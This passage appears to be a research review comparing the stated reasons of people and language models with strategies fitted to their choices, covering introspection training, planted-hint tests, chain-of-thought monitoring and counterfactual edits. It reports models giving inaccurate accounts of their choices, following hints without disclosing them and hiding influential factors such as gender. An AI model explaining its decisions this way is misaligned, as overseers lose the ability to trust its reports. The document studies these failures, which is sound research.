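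This shortcut made sense given the payments. Uncovering all eight values cost 8 cents, which left at most 2 cents even after a correct choice, while guessing without looking earned 5 cents on average. Two of the fitted strategies, WADD and EQW, require people to use all the cues, which would have earned them less than guessing. Seven of the eight trials came from two people who had been classified as TTB users from their choices alone. When Walsh and colleagues grouped people by choices, searches and remarks together, both moved to the compensatory group.

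On the six trials in the second row, people's remarks described their search, but their choices followed a different rule. "This one is better on the top indicator" can accurately describe what someone has just looked at, even if they then read more cues and go with the majority of them. Walsh and colleagues coded such remarks separately from remarks about the decision, which let them tell that these people weren't misdescribing their decisions.

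If the 16 explained trials count as accurate reports, agreement rises from 77% to 95%. That figure is too high, because Walsh and colleagues looked for explanations only where words and choices disagreed. Some of the 72 matches may be accidental, and nobody checked those for errors. The chance baseline is also higher than 50%. If two thirds of the choices and two thirds of the remarks pointed to TTB, they would match 56% of the time even if they were unrelated. The stronger conclusion is that at least three quarters of the contradictions have a plausible cause other than a false explanation. Without the record of uncovered cues, a researcher could not have identified most of those causes.

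Thinking aloud might itself change how people decide. Walsh and colleagues compared participants who thought aloud with a group who worked in silence and found no differences in what people looked at or chose.

### A hundred choices over nine attributes

Morris and colleagues tested explanations that people gave after choosing, which should be harder to give. In three studies, people made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to explain it.

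Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and rated how well each described what they had done:

- They used a single attribute and ignored the rest. The homes differed on every attribute, so this was equivalent to TTB.
- They gave equal weight to every attribute they considered, which is EQW with the option of leaving some attributes out.
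- They noted only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much.

People can combine some of these shortcuts or use none of them, which is WADD, so there are six possible methods. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices and compared the fitted weights and method with the person's report.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
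|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| The same, on each person's top three attributes | .71 | .80 | .42 |
| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations in the second and third rows are lower than those in the first, but not by much for homes. These rows check for two ways people could get a high correlation while knowing little about how they chose. About half of the people in the home studies used one attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Others might know only which attributes they had ignored.

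Some of these results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the first home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of .44. Only three predicted a figure as high as .80. On average, the scientists predicted that 36% of participants would name the whole method, which was almost exactly right.

The evidence on methods is weaker than the evidence on weights. Morris and colleagues compare the 35–47% with a chance level of one in six, but the six methods were not equally common. WADD best described 40% of people across the studies. Someone who knew nothing about their own decisions and always answered "I weighed everything up" would match the fitted method about 40% of the time. The participants did about the same, at 39% overall. Their reports were far from reliable for any one person, but they still contained real information, because people who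 had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who hadn't.

The 40% also bears on earlier research. According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used WADD and so probably misjudged how much people knew. Fitting the wrong strategy would add error, but perhaps less than this suggests, because WADD with freely estimated weights can match the choices of someone who uses one attribute if the other eight weights are zero. The error would be largest with few choices, when chance patterns push the estimates of those eight weights away from zero.

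### Could an observer have done as well?

People could report their decision process accurately without having direct access to it, by remembering that they kept choosing the larger home and inferring that size mattered. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each of several hundred new participants with someone from the earlier studies. These observers saw the 100 pairs of options and the other person's choices, clicked the same buttons, and then answered the same questions about how that person had decided. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

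The observers did worse than the original participants, although they should have done as well if people know their own decisions only by observing their choices. The observers' average correlation with the fitted weights was about .63 for homes and .32 for films, which was lower than the participants' by .17 and .25. The participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly, although the evidence for that difference is much weaker (*p* = .03 in both studies).

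With this control, random errors in the fit can't easily create a gap between the two groups. Both are scored against the same fitted weights and methods, so such errors should reduce both groups' scores. The fit also uses only the choices, which the observers studied. If the fit included an accidental pattern in someone's choices as a preference, an observer could infer the same preference and score higher for it, which would favor the observers over the original participants.

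However, the gap shows only that people had information the observers lacked. That information might be memories of earlier decisions or a belief such as "I hate small homes", which could be true and correctly predict the fitted weight without any insight into the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, choosing from a table of attributes is unlike the choices people had probably made before, and observers demographically similar to their partner did no better than others. These reasons don't rule it out. For example, two people of the same age and background can differ greatly in how much they mind a small home.

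The accuracy of a person's knowledge matters more than its source when judging whether their explanation is faithful. But the observers' scores show how much agreement someone can reach without having made the decision. In a study without this control, a correlation of .63 would look like good self-knowledge.

### Are the figures lower bounds?

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their six methods can't capture every way of choosing. They argue that any mismatch adds noise, which lowers the agreement between people's reports and the fitted strategies, so their figures are lower bounds on people's true accuracy.

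This is right if the errors in the fit are random. Suppose people's reports correlate .90 with their true weights, and random error makes up 20% of the variance in the fitted weights. The observed correlation is then .90 × √.80, or about .80. Similarly, suppose half of a group name their true method, and the fit identifies the true method 85% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other five methods. The observed agreement is then about 44%.

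Model recovery gives some idea of how large this effect is. When Morris and colleagues simulated decision-makers with known methods and weights, their procedure identified the right shortcuts for over 80–90% of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Such errors could account for only a small part of the 53–65% of people who didn't name the fitted method. But recovery tests don't cover people who used a method outside the set.

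The argument fails if the misfit is systematic, because the fit can then err in the same direction as the report. Suppose someone chooses films only by dialogue but believes they choose by plot. If films with good dialogue usually have good plots too, it is hard to tell from the choices which attribute matters, and the fit might give dialogue a weight of .6 and plot a weight of .4. Over nine attributes, this person's report correlates −.13 with their true weights but +.48 with the fitted ones. For someone who chooses by dialogue and knows it, the correlation with the fitted weights is .81, although the report matches the true weights perfectly. If more than about a quarter of the people who choose by dialogue believed they chose by plot, the average correlation with the fitted weights would overstate the group's accuracy.

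The report and the model can also be wrong in the same way. Someone might pick the larger home unless it is on a noisy street, and in that case go by the kitchen. The questionnaire and the model each use a single weight per attribute, so both might give size a high weight and the kitchen a lower one. The correlation would be very high, though neither describes the rule. Morris and colleagues checked for such interactions and for changes of weights during the task, and found no strong violations of their assumptions. That check, rather than the general argument about noise, makes large errors of this kind less likely in these studies.

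The method labels are also biased. Someone who always picks the larger home makes the same choices whether they consider how much larger it is or only which one is larger. The fitted versions of these two methods differ only in how often they predict errors when the sizes are close. If a person makes no errors in 100 choices, and the homes always differ by half the possible range, the data are about 13 times as probable under the "which one is larger" version, because the model's prior assumes moderately noisy choices, with a sensitivity of about 4. The test would then fail a careful person who truthfully says they considered the size of the difference and pass a careless one who says they did not. About half of the people in the home studies used a single attribute, so this bias may help explain why fewer people named the whole method correctly there than in the film study, where only 15%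 did.

Random estimation error therefore probably makes the weight correlations too low, and anything the model leaves out could make them too high or too low.

### When there are too few choices

Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that measuring each person's weights and method takes many choices. Suppose a researcher collects only 27 choices per person over nine attributes, and just 13% of participants name the attribute with their largest fitted weight as most important. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time, so the participants seem to know nothing about their own decisions.

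To interpret the 13%, the researcher needs to know how well a perfectly self-aware person would have done. Suppose the attributes vary independently, and the researcher takes the attribute that agrees with the most choices as the fitted favourite. The table shows how often this would be the attribute that really mattered most:

| Choices that agree with the top attribute | Choices that agree with each of the other eight | Correct after 27 choices | Correct after 100 choices |
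|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 45% | 82% |
| 60% | 56% | 19% | not calculated |

In the first case, perfect reports would match the fit 45% of the time, so a 13% match rate in a large sample would be real evidence that people misjudge what matters to them. In the second, perfect reports would match only 19% of the time, so a 13% rate would be very weak evidence about self-knowledge. A regression that estimates nine separate weights from 27 choices could be even less accurate than this simple count.

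A recovery test on the same 27 trials, using simulated people with realistic weights, would show which case is closer.

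## What language models say and what their choices fit

Researchers have run the same kind of comparison on language models. They can also train a model to follow preferences they have chosen, then check both the fitted strategy and the model's explanation against those preferences.

### One named attribute for each choice

Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without thinking. In every pair of options, each option was better on at least one of the four attributes. For each theme (drugs, policies or software) and model setting, they fitted a regression to choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. The prompt told the models to give no explanation beyond the one-line reply. Models in the thinking settings could reason first, but the comparison uses only the reply, so the study doesn't test chain-of-thought.

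Suppose the regression gave the weights below. The levels low, medium and high count as −1, 0 and 1, so a contribution is the weight times the difference in levels.

| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.0 | high | medium | +1.0 |
| Safety | .9 | medium | low | +.9 |
| Durability | .6 | low | high | −1.2 |
| Adherence | .4 | medium | medium | 0 |

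Option A leads by 0.7, so the regression gives it a 67% probability of being chosen. The revealed driver is efficacy, so if the model replies "A. Safety.", its stated reason counts as a mismatch.

Across all themes and settings, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the new choices. A rule that weighted the attributes equally predicted 69.2%, and one that only counted which option was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. But the attribute the model named matched the revealed driver only 61.0% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes arbitrarily, since they named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of replies when Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border.

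### Why 39% of the named attributes didn't match

Suppose the model replies "B. Durability." to the problem above. Durability is the only sensible reason for choosing B, because it is the only attribute on which B is better. But the driver used for the 61.0% figure comes from the side that the regression predicts, which here is A, so the reply counts as a mismatch. The regressions were wrong about 19.6% of choices. If models always name an attribute that favours their choice, all of those replies are mismatches. They then make up about half of the 39.0% of replies that mismatch, and about 76% of the named attributes match where the regression predicted the choice correctly.

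Another part of the disagreement arises when two attributes contribute almost equally to the choice. Freedman and Toni also defined the driver as the attribute that contributed most to the side the model chose, and sorted the replies by the gap between the two largest contributions to that side. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of replies in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. If the rates in the other two quarters lie in between, the overall rate is between 19% and 34%.

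The 42.0% is very weak evidence against the models' reports. When efficacy contributes 1.0 and safety 0.9, a small error in the fitted weights can reverse their order, so even perfectly accurate reports might match only about half the time. Close calls can't explain the 11.0%, but that figure may make the reports look better than they are. The gap between contributions tends to be large when only one attribute favours the chosen option, and in those cases any sensible reason will match.

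A model could match the driver on the chosen side fairly often without any information about its weights, by naming at random an attribute on which its chosen option is better. If the attribute levels were drawn evenly and the weights were in the proportions 40:25:20:15, this guessing would match about 63% of the time. With any other positive weights, it would still match at least 59% of the time. The 76% is therefore only a modest improvement on plausible guessing.

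On the software problems, GPT-5-nano without thinking named the driver of its choices less often than plausible guessing would. The regression predicted 86.5% of the model's choices, but the attribute the model named matched the driver in 36.8% of all replies, and in at most 43% of the replies where the regression predicted the choice correctly. This is the study's best candidate for a systematically wrong explanation, although the regression could produce the same pattern by ranking two nearly equal attributes in the wrong order.

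Thinking raised the average match from 59% to 70% for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. For Ministral, the match fell from 56% to 44%, but its thinking version is a separately trained model, and the regressions predicted that model's choices less well (65% against 77%).

Some of the gap comes from models changing their answers. Two replies to the same problem named the same attribute only 62.4% of the time, so a single driver for all twelve replies could match at most about 81% of the named attributes. The stated reasons can vary without being false, since a model that switches from drug A to drug B should also change its reason.

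Asking for the reason separately didn't help. When the same model scored each attribute's decisiveness in a fresh context, the top-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. In three of the eight settings, the models also gave positive scores to about 88% of the attributes on which the two options were equal. An attribute on which the options are equal can't have decided the choice, so those scores may instead describe how much the attribute matters in general.

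### Was a lexicographic rule fitted?

Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives to their main regression but did not fit a lexicographic rule such as TTB. One alternative lets a two-level difference count for more or less than twice a one-level difference. The other uses how often the model chose A for each combination of attribute differences, and relies on the first alternative where data are scarce. Both predicted choices about as well as the main regression and identified the same driver in 96% and 93% of cases. The exact form of the weighted sum therefore explains little of the gap.

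This is weaker evidence against other kinds of rule. The 400 training problems cover 232 possible combinations of differences, counting mirror images once. The lookup model therefore had fewer than two problems per combination on average and had to rely heavily on the weighted sum.

If a model had used TTB with one fixed order of attributes, the regression would probably have shown it anyway. By a rough linear approximation, the regression would give the first attribute in that order about two thirds or more of the total weight. In the two settings for which Freedman and Toni report the shares, the top attribute got 40% and 38%.

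But a model could stop at the first attribute in the prompt that differs between the options. The prompts listed the attributes in different orders, and the regression has no term for order, so it would average the choices into a flatter set of weights. Suppose safety comes first in the list and the model truthfully replies "A. Safety." The regression might still identify efficacy as the driver. Fitting a version of take-the-best (TTB) that follows the listed order would test whether the model chooses this way.

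*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) ranks attributes by how often models mention them in their stated reasons and by their estimated influence on the models' hotel choices. The two rankings correlated positively for every model, with correlations from .59 to .85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of total influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of reasons. Brand accounted for 2.0% of influence, though one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons. The omission of list position is good evidence that the reasons were incomplete. The brand figure is harder to interpret because a keyword count doesn't distinguish claims that brand decided the choice from passing descriptions of the hotel.

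### What removing an attribute changed

The best evidence that some of the named attributes were wrong comes from editing the problems. Freedman and Toni did this in three settings where the models answered without thinking: GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral on software. They found 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the driver on the chosen side. Removing the driver from the prompt changed the choice in 186 of them (59.2%), and removing the named attribute changed it in 113 (36.0%). When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the figures were 59.6% for the driver and 30.6% for the named attribute.

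The drivers therefore influenced these choices more than the named attributes did, and errors in the fit alone wouldn't produce that difference. In at least 73 of the 314 cases, removing the driver changed the choice and removing the named attribute did not. The number could be as high as 186, because the published totals don't show how often both removals changed the same choice.

If the same range, 23% to 59% of mismatches, held throughout the study, where total disagreement was 19% to 34%, then roughly 4% to 20% of replies would have named a less influential attribute than the one identified by the fit. This estimate is rough because the models sometimes change their choices without any edit, but it is far below 39%.

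### Trained-in preferences

Plunkett and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed randomly drawn weights, ranging from −100 to 100. The choices were those of 100 imaginary agents, each a character with its own kind of decision, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. They then fitted weights to the models' new choices, and the table shows how closely these fitted weights correlated with other sets of weights.

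| Compared with the fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights | .84 | .87 |
| The model's reports | .54 | .50 |
| Reports by the original model, before any of this training | .10 | −.01 |
| The model's reports, after training to report | .74 | .75 |
| **Characters with no trained-in preferences** | | |
| The model's reports, before training to report | .46 | .40 |
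| The model's reports, after training to report | .71 | .70 |

Nobody knows whether the models in Freedman and Toni's study use a weighted sum. Here, by contrast, a weighted sum produced every training example, so the regression has the same form as the rule the models were trained to imitate. A model could still have learned a simpler rule, such as one that ignores any attribute with a small weight, but the researchers can compare the fitted weights with the ones used to produce the training examples.

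The check also sets a minimum score for a perfect report. If the errors in the fitted weights are random, those weights must correlate at least as strongly with the weights the model really used as with the trained-in ones, so a model that reported its real weights perfectly would have scored at least .84 or .87. The actual scores were .54 and .50. Correcting for random errors in the fit would raise them to at most .64 and .57, so most of the shortfall comes from errors in the reports.

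The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the fitted weights, so the trained models' accuracy can't have come from common sense. For example, a model could not infer from what is generally known about Macbeth that he wants low ceilings.

It is less clear whether the models could report the size of each preference or only its direction. If weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, reports that gave only the direction, and always got it right, would correlate .87 with them. A correlation of .54 could come from reports that gave the right direction 81% of the time and no information about size.

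### What training to report added

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on the correct weights for half of the 100 characters, tested their reports on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to .74 and .75, not far below the .84 and .87 that a perfect report of the trained-in weights would have reached.

The improvement carried over to 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing cereal, whose preferences the researchers had not instilled through training. It therefore didn't come only from repeating weights in the training data, which contained none for these characters. However, part of the improvement may come from learning to use the scale, such as by giving a negative number to an attribute the character wants less of.

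The correlations for new characters also rest on weaker evidence. The researchers estimated those weights from 100 choices per character and had no known rule to check them against, so the weights may not match how the models chose. Common sense could also contribute to the correlations, because a model's guess about what Jean Valjean would like might shape both its choices and its reports. The transfer is good evidence that training made the reports more accurate, but it doesn't show how the models produced them.

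After training, the models' scores were close to the lower end of the range for people choosing homes in the study by Morris and colleagues. Unlike those people, the models had practised with correct answers.

### Could the reports be retrieved facts?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind but don't accept it as proof of introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices might also have taught the model a fact like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which it could retrieve when asked for its weights, without monitoring how it makes any particular decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility too.

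Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states that can't be worked out from the input, and the model must represent something about those states, not just react to them. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal value passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable, but the rule doesn't represent its own processing. On their account, the trained-in preferences largely satisfy the first condition, but it is unclear whether they satisfy the second.

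Their own experiments test other evidence for introspection. In one, language models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states, and simple classifiers that saw only the input performed just as well. In another, models that had seemed to detect tampering with their internal states couldn't reliably tell such tampering from a manipulative prompt. These results are a reason for caution about claims of introspection, but they don't show how GPT-4o produced its reports about Macbeth.

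The objection matters less if we only want to know whether an explanation is accurate, because a retrieved fact can be true. A person who says "I always buy the cheapest one" may also be retrieving a fact. But a stored fact can stop matching the model's choices. If someone trained the model on new choices in which Macbeth prefers high ceilings, its choices might change while the stored fact stayed the same.

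### Good choices before good reports

During training, a model's reports can differ from the weights that fit its choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the character task with open models. At one point in the training of Qwen3-32B, the weights fitted to its choices correlated .82 with the trained-in weights, but its reports correlated only .25 with the fitted weights. Later in the same run, these correlations were .92 and .83. The model was trained only on choices throughout.

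By the same reasoning as before, a perfect report at the earlier point would have scored at least .82. Poor fitting therefore can't explain the .25, which is strong evidence that the reports were inaccurate. Smaller versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their fitted weights. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

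Atkinson and colleagues next looked for what had changed inside the 32-billion-parameter model. Their training added small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to each of its layers, which process the text in sequence. Switching off the adapters layer by layer showed that the information about preferences was five or six layers earlier in the model that reported accurately. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave markedly better reports than training all of them, while training only later layers did not. One explanation is that a model can put preferences into words only if it stores them early enough for its existing language processing to use them.

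They also compared the parts of the network behind choices with the parts behind reports, using 32 matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported them accurately. The average similarity between the two sets of parts, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was .34 in the models that reported accurately and .08 in the others. They also kept only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task those parts restored. The models that reported inaccurately needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to restore the same amount.

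This partly answers the objection about retrieved facts. If training had stored one set of information for choosing and a separate description for reporting, the two tasks should rely on different parts of the model. The overlap suggests that the model uses the same information for both. But that information could be a stored fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", that the model retrieves for both tasks. The report would then name a real cause of the choice without meeting Singh and colleagues' second condition.

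We can't yet use the overlap to judge whether to trust a particular model. The two groups' scores overlapped, and the accurate models were all built on a later stage of training than the inaccurate ones, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the amount of training. Within the earlier model, similarity correlated only weakly (.20) with how accurately the model reported each character's preferences.

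Atkinson and colleagues also let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, though they had trained it without reasoning. When it reasoned first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, including the period when its immediate reports were poor. The model might have worked through imaginary choices before reporting. The result comes from a single training run, and the comparison used the weights the model reported, not its reasoning text.

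### Full chain-of-thought

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have fitted rival strategies to a language model's choices and compared the best-fitting one with the strategy described in the model's full chain-of-thought. Plunkett and colleagues leave chain-of-thought to later work.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses a theory in which players reason to different depths. A player at depth 0 ignores the other player's reasoning, a player at depth 1 chooses the best reply to depth 0, and so on. In some earlier games, different depths lead to the same action, so the action doesn't identify the depth. The paper's new games solve this problem by giving each depth its own action. The paper then checks whether a model's action is the best reply to its stated belief about the other player, and whether the belief and action imply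 the same depth. However, it compares the action only with this stated belief, not with a whole reasoning text.

Other studies cover only one half of the comparison between fitted strategies and stated reasoning. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) fits several rival strategic models to choices and tests them on new games, but treats the fitted depth as a summary of behaviour, not a measure of internal reasoning. *Do Language Models Mix?* examines reasoning texts from matching pennies alongside how often models chose each action. In one role, good play means choosing each action half the time, whatever the prizes, but when one prize was eight times the base amount, the six models that reasoned chose the action leading to it in 95% to 99.7% of replies.

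A coder could easily misread the strategy stated in the reasoning texts. All 48 replies sampled from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and, in the other role, Claude Haiku 5.5 contain a calculation of the ideal probabilities, followed by a reason for picking one action. A coder who stopped reading at the probabilities would code the stated strategy as random mixing and record a mismatch with the choices, even though the full reply is consistent with them.

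A long chain-of-thought can also contain several views that the model later drops. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) analyses 250 games of repeated prisoner's dilemma that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played against opponents with fixed strategies. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers measured which opponent type and which move the model favoured. Against an opponent that copied the model's last move, the model sometimes ended its reasoning favouring the wrong type, but in 94.6% of those rounds it had favoured the right one earlier. The model typically settled on a move only 98% of the way through its reasoning, so someone who classified the reasoning by its opening sentences would often record a view that the model later abandoned.

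As with the one-line replies, the strategy should be fitted to choices made under the same instructions as the explanations. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. For smaller models, a regression on surface cues predicted the answers better than the models' own numerical estimates did. Chain-of-thought prompting shifted models of every size towards using those estimates. If a model reasons before answering and writes "I compared the lengths", the statement may look false when a researcher checks it against a strategy fitted to the model's immediate answers, even though it correctly describes how the model chose after reasoning.

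The wording around the options should be the same in the choice a model explains and in the choices used to fit its decision weights. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical need. These cues also changed how strongly the fitted choices depended on price and quality, in directions that varied by model and cue. A model that says "I mostly went by quality" about a treat could be right, even if weights fitted to its routine purchases show that it chose those mostly by price.

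## Telling an unfaithful explanation from a faulty comparison

When a model's explanation doesn't match the strategy fitted to its choices, the researcher has to determine whether the explanation is false or the comparison is faulty. This requires a stricter definition of unfaithfulness than a mismatch between two labels, and tests that don't depend on the fit.

### False claims and near misses

An explanation is unfaithful if it makes a claim about what produced the choice and the claim is false. Four other problems can cause the same mismatch:

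| Problem | What the model writes | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanation | "I went by the share trend alone" | The weaker cues changed the choice | Change only the weaker cues |
| Incomplete account | "A has the better share trend" | The trend favoured A, and so did the reserves | Collect more replies to the same item |
| Different level of detail | "I mostly go by the share trend" | The trend counted most over the series, but other cues tipped this choice | Compare the statement with the whole series |
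| Text coded wrongly | "A has the trend, but B looks stronger overall" | The model weighed all the cues, and the coder recorded TTB because the reply names only one | Have a second person code the replies |
| Plan badly carried out | "I'll take the stock with the positive trend" | The model misread the row and chose the other stock | See if the mistake persists when the weaker cues are equal |

Researchers disagree most about omissions. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) assumes an explanation implies that any factor it leaves out had no influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that a short text can't list everything in a large computation, so an omission may just be compression. I would record false claims and omissions separately. But if the omitted factor reversed the choice, a reader who relied on the explanation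 would predict the wrong stock, and calling the explanation "incomplete" would understate the problem.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as consistency between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does. By that standard, a model fails if it carries out its stated plan badly, even if it was trying to follow that plan. But bad execution is a different kind of failure from an unfaithful explanation, so judging the explanation depends on whether the mistake was a slip or was caused by a factor the model didn't mention.

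### Planted hints

Researchers can avoid fitting a strategy by adding a factor whose influence they can measure. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed 25% of the time in that test, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was higher in this test, at 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging criteria differed.

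How often explanations count as faithful depends heavily on how they are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 replies in which a model had followed a hint. A keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4% of replies, a keyword search backed by a panel of language models in 82.6%, and a single stricter judge model in 69.7%. With hints that appealed to a professor's opinion, the panel method accepted 883 replies that the strict judge rejected, while the strict judge accepted only two that the panel method rejected. Many of the 883 mentioned the professor without treating the opinion as a reason for the answer. A coder who looks for "share trend" in a stock explanation faces the same difficulty.

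More recent models still follow hints without disclosing them. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models on questions they could usually answer correctly. With simple hints, models gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than in the no-hint baseline, by 3 percentage points for the least affected models and 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, such as working out a letter's position and taking a remainder, the largest excess was 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation. But some models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them, so the smaller excess isn't evidence of greater honesty.

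A model that doesn't acknowledge a hint in one reply may still give it as a reason in another. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many replies to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 replies from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it approached 90%. They take this to suggest that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because if each reply had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 replies would include at least one mention about 90% of the time. At that rate, someone who read a single reply would see no mention of the hint in 87% of cases.

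An explainer that always blames the hint also scores too well on hint tests. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus to explain another model's verdicts from the outside. Claude Opus blamed the user's opinion every time the prompt contained one, including in the 150 cases where the opinion hadn't changed the verdict. It acknowledged real influence 100% of the time, but its explanations didn't distinguish those cases from the ones where the opinion had no effect. A fair test therefore needs to include hints that didn't change the verdict.

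### Damaging the reasoning

A researcher can also corrupt or shorten the written reasoning and see if the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

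If a model answers correctly after a step in its reasoning is corrupted, it may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and fixed it. Jia and Mu used a judge model to separate these cases, and the share it labelled as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time and o4-mini's 88% of the time. Reasoning can still be useful when this figure is low. Written reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics problems by 94 percentage points, yet removing a sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. If two sentences both support an answer, deleting either one may leave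 the answer unchanged, even though the model used both.

Deletion tests may work better on the items that separate TTB from WADD, because the cues on those items conflict. In Basu and Chakraborty's artificial tasks, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time with a single cue and 35% with conflicting cues. Two of the other three models showed smaller increases, and the fourth model's answer already changed 100% of the time with a single cue.

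These tests show whether the text influences the answer, not whether the text is true. A model might choose Stock A immediately because of the share trend and then truthfully write that it did, in which case deleting the sentence would not change the answer. Text can also influence an answer while omitting part of the reason for it. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, kept only the texts that didn't mention the hint, and gave them to the model with the original question. The texts still raised the probability of the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the texts had helped to produce the choice, although they left out the hint that had influenced it.

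### Changing the factors that the explanation names

The most direct test changes one factor in the problem and leaves the rest alone. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and Candidate B a 26-year-old woman, and the model chose B in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the sexes, the model chose A, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

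They measure a factor's effect by how far the edit shifts the distribution of answers:

effect = Σᵧ *p*(*y* | edited) ln [*p*(*y* | edited) / *p*(*y* | original)]

Here *y* is a possible answer, and zero means no change. For gender, the effect is .70 ln(.70/.26) + .30 ln(.30/.74) = .42. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across factors, between these effects and how often the explanations cite each factor as a cause. The score can detect explanations that stress the wrong factors, but not ones that mention all factors too rarely, because a model that mentioned every factor a tenth as often would get the same score.

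Karvonen and colleagues found a clear example without planting one. They had Qwen3-8B pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its stated reason was the show's popularity. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies. Popularity may have helped, but list position clearly mattered more.

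Most explanations aren't that bad. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict how another model would answer a slightly altered case, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Across 18 models, the explanations delivered between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. (If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, that is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%.)

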